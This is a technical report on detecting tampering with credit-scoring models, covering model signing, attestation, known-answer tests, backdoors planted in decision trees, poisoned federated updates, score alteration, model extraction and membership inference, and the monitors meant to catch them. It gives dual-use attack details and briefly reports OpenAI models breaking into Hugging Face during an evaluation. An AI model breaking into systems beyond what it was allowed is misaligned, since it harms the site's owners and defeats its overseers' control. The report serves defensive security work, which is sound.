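An intruder who can write to a bank's scoring server can edit the finished model without poisoning any training data. To detect this, the bank has to check both that the running model is the one it approved and that the approved model was sound. Cryptographic checks can compare the running model with the approved one and raise almost no false alarms. They can't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the bank approved it, and the methods for finding one are slower and much less reliable.

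### Hashes and signatures

A bank can fingerprint a model file with a cryptographic hash, just as it can fingerprint training records. If someone changes the weight on missed payments in the toy scorecard from −0.8 to −0.7, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The bank stores the hash when it approves the model and calculates it again before each use. Replacing the file or editing a scorecard weight or tree threshold produces a mismatch, even if the change affects only one applicant in a million. An untouched file always matches, so the false-positive rate is practically zero.

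The stored hash needs protection too, because an intruder who can replace both the model and the hash can make them match. A digital signature protects it. *Sentry* (2025) describes how this works in Sigstore, a system for signing software. The signer hashes the file and signs the hash with a private key, and the recipient hashes the file again and verifies the signature.

Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, tested a small tool that checks saved models before loading them. It supports common types of credit model, including scikit-learn and XGBoost files. The timing matters because some Python model files can run code while they load, so a check afterwards may come too late. Dhekne tried eight kinds of tampering, and the tool rejected four:

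- a changed model file with the original hash
- an edited hash with the original model file
- an unsigned replacement for a signed model
- a replacement signed with an untrusted key

It accepted the other four, in which someone replaced both the model and an unsigned hash, edited unsigned descriptive details, signed a new model with the real key, or put back an old model that still had a valid signature. Dhekne chose the cases to show the protection's limits and predicted every result, so four out of eight is not a detection rate.

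Modelstamp uses the same secret key to sign models and to check signatures, so an intruder who steals the key from the scoring server can sign a new model. With a public-key signature, the server holds only the public key, which can check signatures but not make them. To sign a new model, an intruder would have to reach the system where the bank signs its models.

Public-key signatures also don't stop an attacker from putting back an old model, since the signature on last year's scorecard remains valid. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, suggests that the check should also require the expected model name and version. A bank with only a few scoring models can also keep a separate list of the exact hashes it currently accepts. This would catch both an old model and a new one signed with a stolen key, provided the thief can't edit the list.

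The signature also has to cover everything that affects the score. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign the model weights but not the surrounding code and settings, which an attacker can then change. Signing and checking the whole bundle prevented that attack. In credit scoring, the surrounding code calculates the debt ratio, converts the odds into points and applies the cutoff. If an intruder lowers the cutoff from 590 to 560, the applicant with 571 points gets her loan even though the model hasn't changed.

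### Current standards and costs

The main standard is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, from an industry foundation for open-source security. Version 1.0 came out in April 2025. The signer signs a list of hashes covering every file in a model's folder. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), the specification supports plain keys, certificates and "keyless" signing, in which the signer proves their identity through a login instead of keeping a long-lived key. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker could sign with a stolen login instead.

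Model producers have adopted the standard faster than model users. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, but Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that checking signatures when a model goes into service was still manual. A proposal for attesting a model's whole life, from training data to output, is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards.

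Lenders that download models have good reason to check signatures instead of trusting the download site. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* (Crosman, 2026) describes the incident as a warning to banks, although it did not affect the financial industry directly.

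Checking a credit model for changes takes little time. Dhekne's tool took 0.032 seconds for a 10-megabyte file and 3.3 seconds for a gigabyte. Kliukovkin tested files the size of large language models. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing in a separate pass afterwards added 7% for a 14-gigabyte file and 53% for a 140-gigabyte one.

The organisational work may be a greater burden than the computing. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every transformation of a model needs a new hash and signature. A bank therefore has to sign the new file whenever it converts its trees into a faster format or makes a small update. The experiments in *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* showed that an update can put a backdoor into a finished model, so a bank that signs updates automatically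 could sign a model that contains a backdoor.

An intruder who controls the storage can delete the model's signature, so Kliukovkin argues that the system must refuse to start the model if the signature check fails for any reason, including a missing signature. The same intruder can then stop the bank from scoring anyone. For a lender, this is usually better than running a model that may have been altered, since staff notice at once when scoring stops.

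### Changes after the model has loaded

A check made when a model loads can't detect later changes. Kliukovkin describes this gap in KServe, a system for running models. KServe fetches the model files once, at startup, and other programs with access to the same storage could edit them after they are checked. If only the scoring program restarts, it reads the files again without a new check.

An intruder may also change the copy of the model in the computer's memory without changing the file. Changing even one bit can matter. Computers commonly store a weight as 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the rough size, and 23 for the fraction. The table shows how flipping one bit in the toy scorecard's weight for missed payments affects the score of the applicant with 571 points.

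| Flipped bit | New weight | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | 571 |
| Last bit of the fraction | −0.79999995 | 571 |
| Last bit of the exponent | −1.6 | 548 |
| Sign | +0.8 | 617 |
| First bit of the exponent | about −3 × 10³⁸ | Absurdly low |

Flipping the sign bit is the most dangerous of these for the lender, because missed payments then raise the score and the result still looks normal. Faulty hardware or radiation can flip bits by accident. An attacker's program on the same machine can sometimes flip them deliberately by accessing nearby memory very rapidly. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, but several at once can get past it.

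To detect changes to the model in memory, the bank can hash that memory just after a verified load and repeat the calculation on a schedule. If the bank receives 100,000 applications a year and checks every ten minutes, about two applications arrive between checks on average. An intruder who can write to memory at will could change a weight while one application is scored and restore it before the next check. The check also has to run somewhere that the intruder can't alter.

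### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation is useful when an intruder controls the server and can make its software report that nothing has changed. The processor hashes the program and the model as they load into a protected area of memory. It signs the hashes with a key built into the chip and sends them to another computer, which compares them with the approved values. Software on the server can't forge the signature unless the intruder breaks the hardware's protection.

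Basic attestation reports only the state at loading, so it can miss later changes in memory. Some processors also encrypt the protected area and detect interference with it, but a flaw in the approved program can still change the model. Attestation also can't establish that the applicant's data are true. A protected area doesn't guarantee secrecy either. *TrEEStealer* (2026) shows how an attacker can copy a decision tree from one by observing side effects of the calculation.

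The table compares the checks on the assumption that the memory check takes its reference just after loading and that attestation compares the model with one exact approved hash. The last column covers known-answer tests, which rescore fixed applications and compare the results with recorded scores.

| Attack | Signature at loading | Repeated memory check | Attestation at loading | Known-answer test |
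|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced file | Catches | Misses | Catches | Catches if a test score changes |
| Scorecard weight edited in the file | Catches | Misses | Catches | Usually catches |
| Tree threshold edited in the file | Catches | Misses | Catches | Catches if a test record lies between the old and new thresholds |
| Memory bit flipped after loading | Misses | Catches at the next check | Misses | Catches if a test score changes |
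| New model signed with a stolen key | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches if a test score changes |
| Backdoor present at approval | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the bank chooses a set of applications, records the approved model's scores for them, and rescores them every hour or every night. A finished scorecard or tree ensemble normally gives the same answer every time, so the bank should investigate any difference beyond rounding. The test covers the scoring system as it runs, including the code around the model, so it can detect a flipped bit or a changed conversion formula even if nobody anticipated that attack.

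A software update can also change test scores. Dhekne's tool records the versions of the libraries a model relies on, and in 14 trials it reported the relevant changes and ignored unrelated ones. If a test score changes on the day of a library update, the update is a likely cause. But because the tool reads version numbers, it would presumably miss a tampered library that keeps its number. A known-answer test might catch it.

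The chance of catching a change depends on how many applicants it affects. If it alters the scores of a share $p$ of the population from which the bank drew its $k$ random test records, then

$$\text{chance of detection} = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a change affects 0.1% of applicants, a test on 1,000 records has a 63% chance of including at least one affected applicant, and a test on 3,000 has a 95% chance. The table shows how many records the bank needs for a 95% chance when the change affects other shares of applicants. The shares in the table are invented.

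| Change | Applicants affected | Test records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on missed payments set to zero | 20% | 14 |
| Debt-ratio threshold moved from 0.35 to 0.40 | 3% | 99 |
| New rule for one small occupation | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| New rule for one applicant in a million | 0.0001% | About 3 million |

The bank can detect changed thresholds better with chosen records than with random ones, by placing one record just below each threshold and one just above it. The overdraft forest described earlier had 500 trees of up to eight levels, so it had at most 255 thresholds per tree, or 127,500 in total. Testing them all would take at most 255,000 records, which a computer can score overnight. The bank should compare exact scores rather than decisions, since one altered tree out of 500 will rarely reverse a decision.

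Testing random genuine records still misses a rare secret trigger. No genuine record has the toy backdoor's combination of job code 47 and a €7,350 loan, so $p$ is zero and the test will never reveal the rule, however many records the bank scores. The bank could invent records and try every combination, but it doesn't know which features matter. With 46 features of 100 possible values each, there are about 15 billion combinations of three features. At 10,000 scores a second, testing them all against a single background record would take more than two weeks. Testing combinations of four would take about 50 years.

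If the intruder added the trigger after approval, the bank can do better by rescoring every real application on a separate, protected copy of the approved model. The two scores will differ on any application that uses the trigger, however rare the trigger is. Rescoring takes very little computing power for a small scorecard.

If the bank always uses the same test records, an intruder who learns which ones they are can change the model without changing those records' scores, or make the server return the recorded answers. The bank can reduce this risk by mixing the test records into ordinary traffic and replacing them regularly. It can also rescore real applications, so that there are no special records for the intruder to recognise.

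### Hidden rules in saved trees

None of these comparisons can expose a backdoor added before approval, for instance while the model file was awaiting review. Adding one to a decision tree is simple. In the toy tree, an intruder can insert two questions above the "default" result for high-debt borrowers, one about the job code and one about the loan amount. Applicants who match both go to a new "repaid" result, and all others still go to "default".

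*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents EKiML, a research tool that can hide such rules in trees and try to recover them. To hide a rule, it can edit the saved tree directly or add records to the training data. In a random forest, direct editing has to change only a bare majority of the trees, such as 251 out of 500.

EKiML's developers tested direct edits on six datasets, including tables of medical measurements and computer characteristics. The hidden rule worked on every record containing the trigger. In a forest of 300 trees that predicted malware infections, the developers changed three or four paths per altered tree, and accuracy on ordinary records stayed at 71.0%. The edit took about eight minutes and made each altered tree at most two levels deeper. A lender that reviewed accuracy or tree size would have little reason to suspect the edit.

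Boosted trees may be easier to edit. They add up the outputs of all their trees, so one very large new output could outweigh the rest. The bank might spot it by listing the largest outputs in the file, and the intruder would have to spread the effect over many trees to hide it.

A plain scorecard gives an intruder less room to hide a rule because it adds separate points for each feature. It can't raise the score for the combination of job code 47 and €7,350 without also changing the scores of people who have only one of the two. A reviewer can read all its weights in a few minutes. The intruder would more likely hide the rule in the code around the scorecard, so the reviewer needs to read that too.

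### Recovering a hidden rule

EKiML searches for rules by examining the paths that records take through the trees. A triggered record gets its decision for an unusual reason, so its combination of paths may differ from those of all trusted training records with the same decision. In the developers' tests, this comparison separated triggered records from ordinary ones well. It requires the complete model and a trusted set of training data, and it can also flag honest applicants who are unusual.

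The tool then works out the rule from the suspicious records by searching for a small set of feature values that would send other records down the same paths. The developers tried this with 50 triggered and 50 ordinary records for each dataset. For the directly edited forests, the tool recovered the exact rule on four of the six datasets and the rule plus one unnecessary feature on the other two. For forests with a rule planted through training data, the recovered rule worked on 52% to 100% of the test records.

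The worked example by Berthier and colleagues, which used smartphone motion-sensor data, shows how imprecise the output can be. The hidden rule used three of 561 features. Planting it in a decision tree took 44 seconds and required adding 184 records to the 7,209 original training records. The search took 115 seconds and returned 16 suspected rules. All of them included one of the three trigger features and some included a second, but none included the third. Such a list would give a lender a starting point, but the lender would still have to investigate.

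Forests take much longer. Recovering the rule from the malware forest took 3.7 hours, while planting it took eight minutes. The developers proved that their version of the search is NP-complete, whereas planting a rule is always fast. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) had already proved that finding any input that gives a chosen output from a tree ensemble is NP-complete, but noted that the trees people train in practice may be easier. A few hours is acceptable for a model that a bank approves once a year.

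A more serious limitation is that the tests gave the tool records containing the backdoor's trigger. A bank may have no such records when it is deciding whether to approve a model, because nobody has used the backdoor yet. The method is therefore better suited to explaining an attack after suspicious applications have appeared. Detection can be even harder for neural networks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that no efficient test can find under standard cryptographic assumptions, as a later section explains.

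### Pruning as a remedy

Pruning removes parts of a model that ordinary records hardly use, in the hope of removing any hidden rule with them. The bank does not have to find the rule first. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) tested this on random forests of 100 trees that classify network traffic as normal or malicious. They trained the forests to classify malicious traffic as normal if a technical value that usually stays constant varied slightly. They then ran clean records through the trees and removed the least-used leaves, the end points of the trees.

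On one dataset, pruning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to almost zero. Accuracy stayed above 99% even with 90% of the leaves removed, and a clean set one-hundredth of the original size was enough. The accuracy figure is less impressive because, judging by the study's other results, only about 3% of the traffic was malicious. A lender with few defaults should check how many of them the pruned model still catches.

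On the other dataset, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time after pruning. Bachl and colleagues explain that the value also varied in some ordinary traffic there, so clean records used some of the same leaves. An attacker in credit scoring could exploit this by choosing a trigger that a few honest applicants share. The scores of honest applicants with rare combinations of features may also depend on little-used leaves, so pruning could make those scores less accurate.

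EKiML's developers got a much worse result with a standard form of pruning, which removes whole branches that do not help accuracy on clean data. After pruning, the directly edited rules still worked on every triggered record in all six datasets, and those planted through training data worked on 89% to 100%. The developers think the direct edits survived because they sat higher in the trees, above branches that ordinary records need. Bachl and colleagues' method removes individual leaves, so it might work better against such edits, but neither team tested this.

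Bachl and colleagues also tried both steps of fine-pruning on a neural network. Neither step removed the backdoor, and the extra training on clean data took more computing than training a new network. Plots of the network's average output did show the trigger, as a sharp dip at certain values of the altered feature. The plots also showed a suspicious pattern that came from how the datasets were made, not from an attack. For the toy backdoor, a plot of loan amounts would show almost nothing at €7,350, because the rule also requires job code 47 and very few records have it.

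If the bank suspects that someone edited the model between training and approval, it can repeat the training with the archived data, the same settings and software versions, and the same starting point for the random number generator, then compare the two models. A scorecard fitted twice to the same data should have practically identical weights. Two tree ensembles can match exactly if the software avoids small differences in the order of calculation, so an added branch would be obvious. Retraining is a strong test for edited files, but it misses any backdoor that came from the training data because the retrained model will have it too.

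### Altered updates in shared training

In federated learning, several banks train one model without pooling their customers' records. A coordinator sends each bank the current model. Each bank trains it a little on its own customers' records and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the model's weights. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round. An intruder inside one bank can send an altered update to influence the model that all the banks use.

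Suppose five banks train the toy scorecard, whose weight on missed payments is −0.8. Four honest banks send changes of −0.01, −0.02, −0.02 and −0.03 for this weight, and an intruder at the fifth sends +4.08. The average change is +0.8, so the weight becomes zero in one round and missed payments no longer affect the score.

A signature on each update would show whether someone had altered it on the way to the coordinator. It would not help here, because the intruder is inside the bank and can use the bank's key. The coordinator instead has to compare the updates with one another. It can do so in several ways:

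- It can use the median instead of the average. In the example, the median is −0.02, and the intruder has almost no influence.
- It can limit the size of any change. With a limit of 0.05, the average becomes −0.006.
- It can measure how far each update lies from the others and reject the most distant.
- It can compare directions and question an update that pushes most weights the opposite way.

All of these methods assume that honest banks send similar updates, which may not be true. Suppose the fifth bank is honest but lends mainly to seasonal workers, who often miss a payment in winter and catch up in summer. A missed payment predicts default less well for them, so the bank correctly sends +0.10. The median ignores this update, and a distance test may raise a false alarm by rejecting it. The shared model then penalizes seasonal workers too heavily for missed payments. If the coordinator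 widens the limits to accept +0.10, an intruder can send +0.10 too.

A small change can build up over many rounds. If the fifth bank's true update is −0.02 and the intruder sends +0.10 instead, the average moves by an extra 0.024 each round. After 30 rounds the shift would total 0.72, almost enough to cancel the original weight. The drift would be slower than this, because the honest banks' updates would partly reverse it as the model became worse for their customers.

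Zeng and colleagues describe attacks on shared credit-risk and fraud models that exploit these weaknesses. Some attacks keep small changes pointing in the same direction from round to round, some imitate the pattern of positive and negative changes in honest updates, and others alter only a few influential weights. Their survey also includes backdoors that attackers plant through updates to influence credit approval. They list differences between banks' data among the conditions that general research on attacks tends to leave out.

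An intruder who alters only a few weights can evade a test that measures an update's total distance from the average. In a neural network with 10,000 weights, honest updates might typically differ from the average by 0.01 per weight. The total distance of an honest update would then be √(10,000 × 0.01²), or 1.0. If an intruder changes one weight by a further 0.5, the total rises only to about 1.12. A distance test could easily accept that update, although the change is 50 times the usual size. Checking each weight separately would reveal it, unless the banks' customers differ so much that large individual changes are normal.

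The coordinator can also compare each bank's updates with its own past ones. The bank for seasonal workers would look normal when it sends +0.10 again, and a sudden change at any bank would stand out. This fails if the intruder was there from the beginning or changes the updates slowly. The test on trusted loans described for poisoned records can also screen updates. The trusted loans have to include seasonal workers, or an honest improvement for them will look useless. Even then, the test will miss a backdoor that only a rare trigger activates.

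Privacy protection can prevent most of these comparisons. An update may reveal something about a bank's customers, so some systems encrypt the updates so that the coordinator can see only their sum. In the example, the coordinator would see a total change of +4.00 and could tell that something was wrong, but not which bank had sent the abnormal update. With the smaller change of +0.10, the total would be +0.02, which looks ordinary.

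## Experiments on detecting misuse and alteration of scores

Even when a lender's data and model are intact, an intruder can replace a score on its way to the loan officer, or collect enough genuine scores to copy the model or learn who once borrowed from the bank. Standard checks should catch most replaced scores. Copying the model is much harder to detect, because an outsider may need fewer queries to copy a simple scorecard than most published monitors need before they start testing.

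### Scores changed after the model has computed them

Message authentication protects a score while it travels between two systems. The scoring server and the decision system share a secret key. The server uses the key to calculate a short code, called a tag, from the message and sends both. The decision system repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. If an intruder on the network changes a score from 571 to 671, the old tag no longer matches, and the intruder has no practical way to make a new one without the key. Like model hashes, message authentication produces almost no false alarms.

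The message should contain the application number, the time and the model version as well as the score, and the tag should cover all of them. If the tag covers only the score, an intruder can record a genuine 671 from someone else's application and send it, with its valid tag, in place of the 571. Message authentication fails if the intruder steals the key, changes the score before the server calculates the tag, or changes it after the decision system has checked the tag.

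An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. In one common design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If an intruder edits a logged score, the hash of that entry changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate all the later hashes, so the lender should regularly send the latest hash to a separate system. The lender can use the log to detect edited entries, but not to confirm that an entry was correct when it was recorded.

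The lender can check that by recomputing past scores from the stored inputs and comparing them with the scores it acted on. Suppose the applicant with 571 points got her loan, although the cutoff was 590. The lender reconciles her file as follows.

| Item | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Feature database, with a hash that matches the one from the decision day | Debt ratio 0.30, one missed payment |
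| Recomputed score | Protected copy of the model in use that day | 571 |
| Logged score | Append-only log of the scoring server | 571 |
| Score used | Decision system | 671 |
| Decision | Loan account | Approved |

The first three items agree, so the score probably changed after the server logged it. Staff would examine the connection and the decision system, and ask whether an employee had approved a correction. If the log also contained 671, they would look at the scoring server instead. If the recomputed score were 671 too, the output would be consistent with the model, and staff could detect false inputs only by comparing them with outside records.

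If an intruder has altered 50 of 100,000 scores, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. The bank would need to recompute about 5,800 scores for a 95% chance. Since rescoring takes little computing, the bank might as well recompute all the scores and reserve sampling for checks that need people, such as comparing the inputs with payslips. Recomputing can produce false alarms if the bank loads the wrong model version, or if a bureau's later correction has overwritten the original inputs. Storing the inputs and the version number with each score prevents most of these false alarms.

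None of the studies described here is a controlled experiment on altered scores in a credit system, so these checks have no measured detection or false-positive rates. The argument that they work relies on cryptography and arithmetic. A lender could run such an experiment cheaply by having a test team alter some scores in a copy of its system and counting how many the checks find.

### How few queries it takes to copy a scorecard

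Model extraction leaves every score correct, so none of the checks above can detect it. For a logistic model with 20 features, the mathematics is simple:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{20}x_{20}$$

The outsider chooses the feature values $x$ and receives the probability $p$. Only the constant $b$ and the 20 weights $w$ are unknown. Each answer gives one linear equation in these 21 unknowns, so 21 answers are enough to solve for them, provided that no equation follows from the others.

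The toy scorecard has two features, so three queries are enough.

| Debt ratio | Missed payments | Probability returned | ln(odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.98787 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.91683 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.97340 | 3.6 |

The first answer gives the constant, 4.4. Raising the debt ratio by 0.5 lowers the result by 2, so the ratio's weight is −4. One missed payment lowers the result by 0.8.

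In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used queries to copy logistic models trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. No query depends on an earlier answer, so an attacker can send them all in one batch.

An alarm based on query volume is of little use against an attack of only 21 queries, because a threshold low enough to catch the attacker would also flag legitimate users. A couple comparing loan amounts and repayment periods on a quote site could send that many queries in an evening, and a busy broker might send them in a morning.

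Real scorecards can be harder to copy than this. Many divide each feature into bands and give each band its own points, which adds unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues dealt with banding when they copied an income model they had trained themselves on Amazon's prediction service. Finding the edges of the bands and solving the equations took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes, and cost about 15 cents.

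An outsider using a public quote form can't set the features that come from a credit bureau. If the form takes five numerical answers that enter the formula directly, six queries about the same person reveal the weights of those answers, but the effect of that person's bureau file can't be separated from the constant. A partner lender that sends complete records to the model can set the bureau features, and so can an intruder who steals the partner's login.

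### What different kinds of answer reveal

Lenders can make copying harder by revealing less, but rounding doesn't help much. On the toy scorecard, raising the debt ratio from 0 to 1 lowers the score in whole points from 629 to 513, a drop of 116 points. The exact drop is 115.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on logistic models with several possible outcomes. Rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places did not affect the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the copies were still much better than those made without probabilities.

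An approve-or-decline answer shows only which side of the cutoff an application is on. An outsider can still find the cutoff by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Locating it to within 0.001 on the debt ratio takes about ten answers. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, one such method needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy a logistic model effectively, roughly 50 times as many as when the model returned probabilities. A more efficient method needed 827 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the original on over 99% of tested inputs. If the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, copying a model with 20 features would take roughly 400 to 1,000 queries, which a volume alarm has a better chance of catching.

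Reason codes show which features lower a score the most. Suppose the lender counts lost points from a baseline of no missed payments and a debt ratio of zero. For a person with one missed payment, the main reason changes from the missed payment to the debt ratio when the ratio passes 0.20. An outsider who finds this point learns that one missed payment lowers the score as much as a debt ratio of 0.20, so the weight on the debt ratio is five times the weight on missed payments.

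If the lender returns numerical SHAP values instead of a ranked list, copying the model becomes very easy. In the earlier SHAP example, a debt ratio of 0.13 had a value of 0.88, and a ratio of 0.30 would have a value of 0.20. The value falls by 0.68 as the ratio rises by 0.17, so the weight is −4. Two queries that differ in every feature would reveal all 20 weights in the same way. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, notes that one query is enough if the lender returns a gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each feature.

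Some lenders may also want to tell refused applicants what would change the decision, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. The applicant with 571 points might learn that a debt ratio of 0.136 would have been low enough. This helps her, but it also gives an outsider a point on the cutoff line that would otherwise take about ten approve-or-decline answers to find. *SoK* reports that adding privacy noise to such explanations for neural networks made them much less useful for copying the models. The noise would presumably also make the advice less accurate for honest applicants.

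### Copying decision trees

Precise outputs can be used to work out a decision tree's structure, even though the tree has no equation to solve. The end points of a tree often return different confidence values, so Tramèr and colleagues used each value to identify the path an input had taken. They then changed one feature at a time and searched for the thresholds where the path changed.

They tested the method on a tree trained on German Credit, the small public loan dataset. They set the tree up on BigML, an online machine-learning service, and queried it from another account. Copying every path of the 26-leaf tree exactly took 1,722 queries and about 17 minutes, or 1,150 queries when they used the service's option to leave some features blank. Rounding to three or four decimal places was enough to severely weaken the attack on most of their classification trees, so rounding worked better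 here than for logistic models. They expected forests of many trees to be harder to copy but did not test any.

Counterfactual explanations make trees easier to copy. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) tested an attack that uses them on six datasets, including German Credit and a set of 29,623 credit card customers, some of whom had defaulted. According to *SoK*, the attack recovered trees exactly and in many settings needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 2016 method. The attack requires each explanation to give the smallest nearby change that reverses the decision. That change is also the most useful advice for an applicant, so a lender that made its explanations vaguer would probably make them less helpful.

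Attackers can also combine queries with hardware faults. In *BarkBeetle*, Wang, Sander and colleagues (2025) briefly disturbed a processor's power supply to make the processor take the wrong branch at a chosen point in a decision tree. By comparing the faulty answers with normal ones, they could work out which feature and threshold the tree used at that point. In simulation, the method copied a tree for predicting Bitcoin prices with 4,092 queries, compared with 11,460 for the 2016 method. It needed only slightly fewer queries on small trees. None of the five datasets concerned credit.

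Wang and colleagues demonstrated the faults on a small test board with its glitch detection switched off. Copying the tree, which predicted diabetes and had 11 leaves, took only 29 faulty runs in simulation, but many attempts on the real board failed. The researchers give the number of extra runs as 703 in one place and about 1,900 in another. An attacker would normally need physical access to a bank's server to do this. Software attacks that flip bits in memory might not need it, but the researchers did not try them on trees. They also consider the method impractical for recovering individual nodes of boosted trees, because the final sum hides each tree's output.

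The faults could make this attack easier to detect than ordinary copying. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring the voltage with sensors and repeating important calculations to see whether the results agree. Recomputing past scores would give a lender a similar safeguard, because it would reveal logged scores that don't follow from their inputs.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference exploits small differences between how a model treats records it was trained on and how it treats other records. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which the attacker trains imitation models on similar data and studies how they respond to records inside and outside their training sets. Suppose imitation models trained with a neighbour's record typically give him a 95% chance of repayment, and those trained without it give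 him 88%. If the bank's model returns 94%, his record was probably in its training data. Since the bank trains on approved loans, this suggests he once borrowed from it.

There is much less evidence on membership inference against lending models than on extraction. *Training data membership inference via Gaussian process meta-modeling* (2025) lists a credit card fraud dataset among its sources, but those records describe payments, not loans. None of the studies described here gives a success rate for membership inference on a credit-scoring model. Fully grown trees are probably more exposed than a plain scorecard because one record can strongly affect the trees but should barely affect the scorecard, as in Alparslan's poisoning experiments.

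Membership queries are hard for a query monitor to detect because they can look like ordinary requests about real people. Repeated requests about the same person would be more suspicious. However, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that an attacker can first copy the model and then study the copy offline. Tramèr and colleagues tested this approach in a related attack that reconstructs faces from a face-recognition model. Recovering 40 faces directly would have taken about 800,000 queries, while copying the model first took about 41,000 and left no further queries for the owner to monitor.

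### Monitors that look for copying

Detection can't protect a model on its own, as Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) point out in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks and defences. It lets the owner know that someone is trying to copy the model or has already done so. A useful monitor therefore has to alert the owner before the copy is good enough to use.

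Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, tried to measure how much of a decision tree each user could have learned. Their monitor trains its own tree on a user's queries and the answers. It then compares how well this tree and the original separate a set of validation records by outcome:

$$\text{extraction status} = 100 \times \frac{\text{information gain of the user's tree}}{\text{information gain of the original tree}}$$

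Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome after a tree has sorted the records. In the toy dataset, 160 of the 1,000 loans defaulted. The original tree splits the loans at a debt ratio of 0.35, for an information gain of 0.211 bits. Suppose the answers a user has received so far suggest a split at 0.50, which leaves 900 loans with 90 defaults on one side and 100 loans with 70 defaults on the other. The gain is then 0.124 bits, and the extraction status is 0.124/0.211, or 59%. The owner chooses the extraction status that triggers a warning.

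The other measure draws a box around the user's queries at each end point of the tree and calculates how much of the possible range the boxes cover. It can combine the boxes of several users who may be working together. In a test with ten users who each sent 1,000 queries, the highest coverage was 28% for a single user, 51% for three users together and 69% for five. A warning level of 60% would have missed every individual user but caught the group of five.

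The tests used tax, survey and email data, and the attackers sent either random queries or the path-finding queries of 2016. Kesarwani and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. This omission matters because the monitor measures what a user could have learned, regardless of intention, so an honest broker with thousands of varied clients would also reach a high status.

*PRADA* (2018) introduced a monitor of the same name that checks the spacing of each client's queries. For each new query, it calculates the distance to the nearest earlier query that received the same answer. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary queries, but many attacks change inputs in fixed steps and so repeat the same distances. The monitor uses the Shapiro-Wilk test to measure how well the distances fit a bell curve, expressed as a number, $W$, between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if $W$ falls below a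 chosen threshold, but it needs more than 100 queries before it can start.

The experiments used images of handwritten digits and traffic signs. For the digits, the monitor caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. For the traffic signs, the setting that gave no false alarms missed one of four attacks. A stricter setting caught all four within 5,020 queries, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That rate excludes clients who sent series of photographs of the same sign, which set off many false alarms. Loan applicants who try amounts of €10,000, then €9,500, then €9,000 would produce similar series of closely spaced queries.

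An attacker can hide the unusual distances by adding dummy queries, but in the tests this took 300% to 1,000% more queries, which would make an alarm on query volume more useful. Using realistic inputs from another source is easier. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA's spacing test fails to detect attackers who send natural images from other datasets. The equivalent in lending would be to send records from a public loan dataset. Ordinary-looking queries like these are hard to detect in principle, for reasons covered in a later section.

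Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, developed VarDetect to catch such attackers too. A neural network converts each query into a short list of numbers, and the monitor compares a user's last 100 queries with the training data. The comparison uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can be written as

$$\text{MMD}^2 = S_{\text{within A}} + S_{\text{within B}} - 2\,S_{\text{between A and B}}$$

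where $S$ is the average similarity of pairs of records. If the queries and the training data come from the same population, records are about as similar across the two sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. A set of strange queries has a higher MMD even if no single query would justify an alarm.

The tests used images of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. With a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect flagged all three main kinds of attacker on every dataset and did not flag either kind of honest user. Pal and colleagues report only whether VarDetect raised an alarm, so they don't give a false-positive rate. With a stricter threshold of 0.25, VarDetect also flagged honest users on two datasets when their images belonged to categories missing from the training data. A lender would have the same problem with an honest broker who starts to serve a new group of customers.

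The researchers also tested VarDetect against attackers who mixed their queries with honest ones. The stricter threshold caught attackers whose own queries made up 15% of the total, with one exception on the traffic signs. On the clothing images, it missed those at 5%. An attempt to disguise individual queries using full knowledge of the neural network failed in every test. However, the alarm didn't always come early enough. One attacker still got a copy of the clothing model with 75.5% accuracy after VarDetect blocked further queries, compared with 84.7% without VarDetect.

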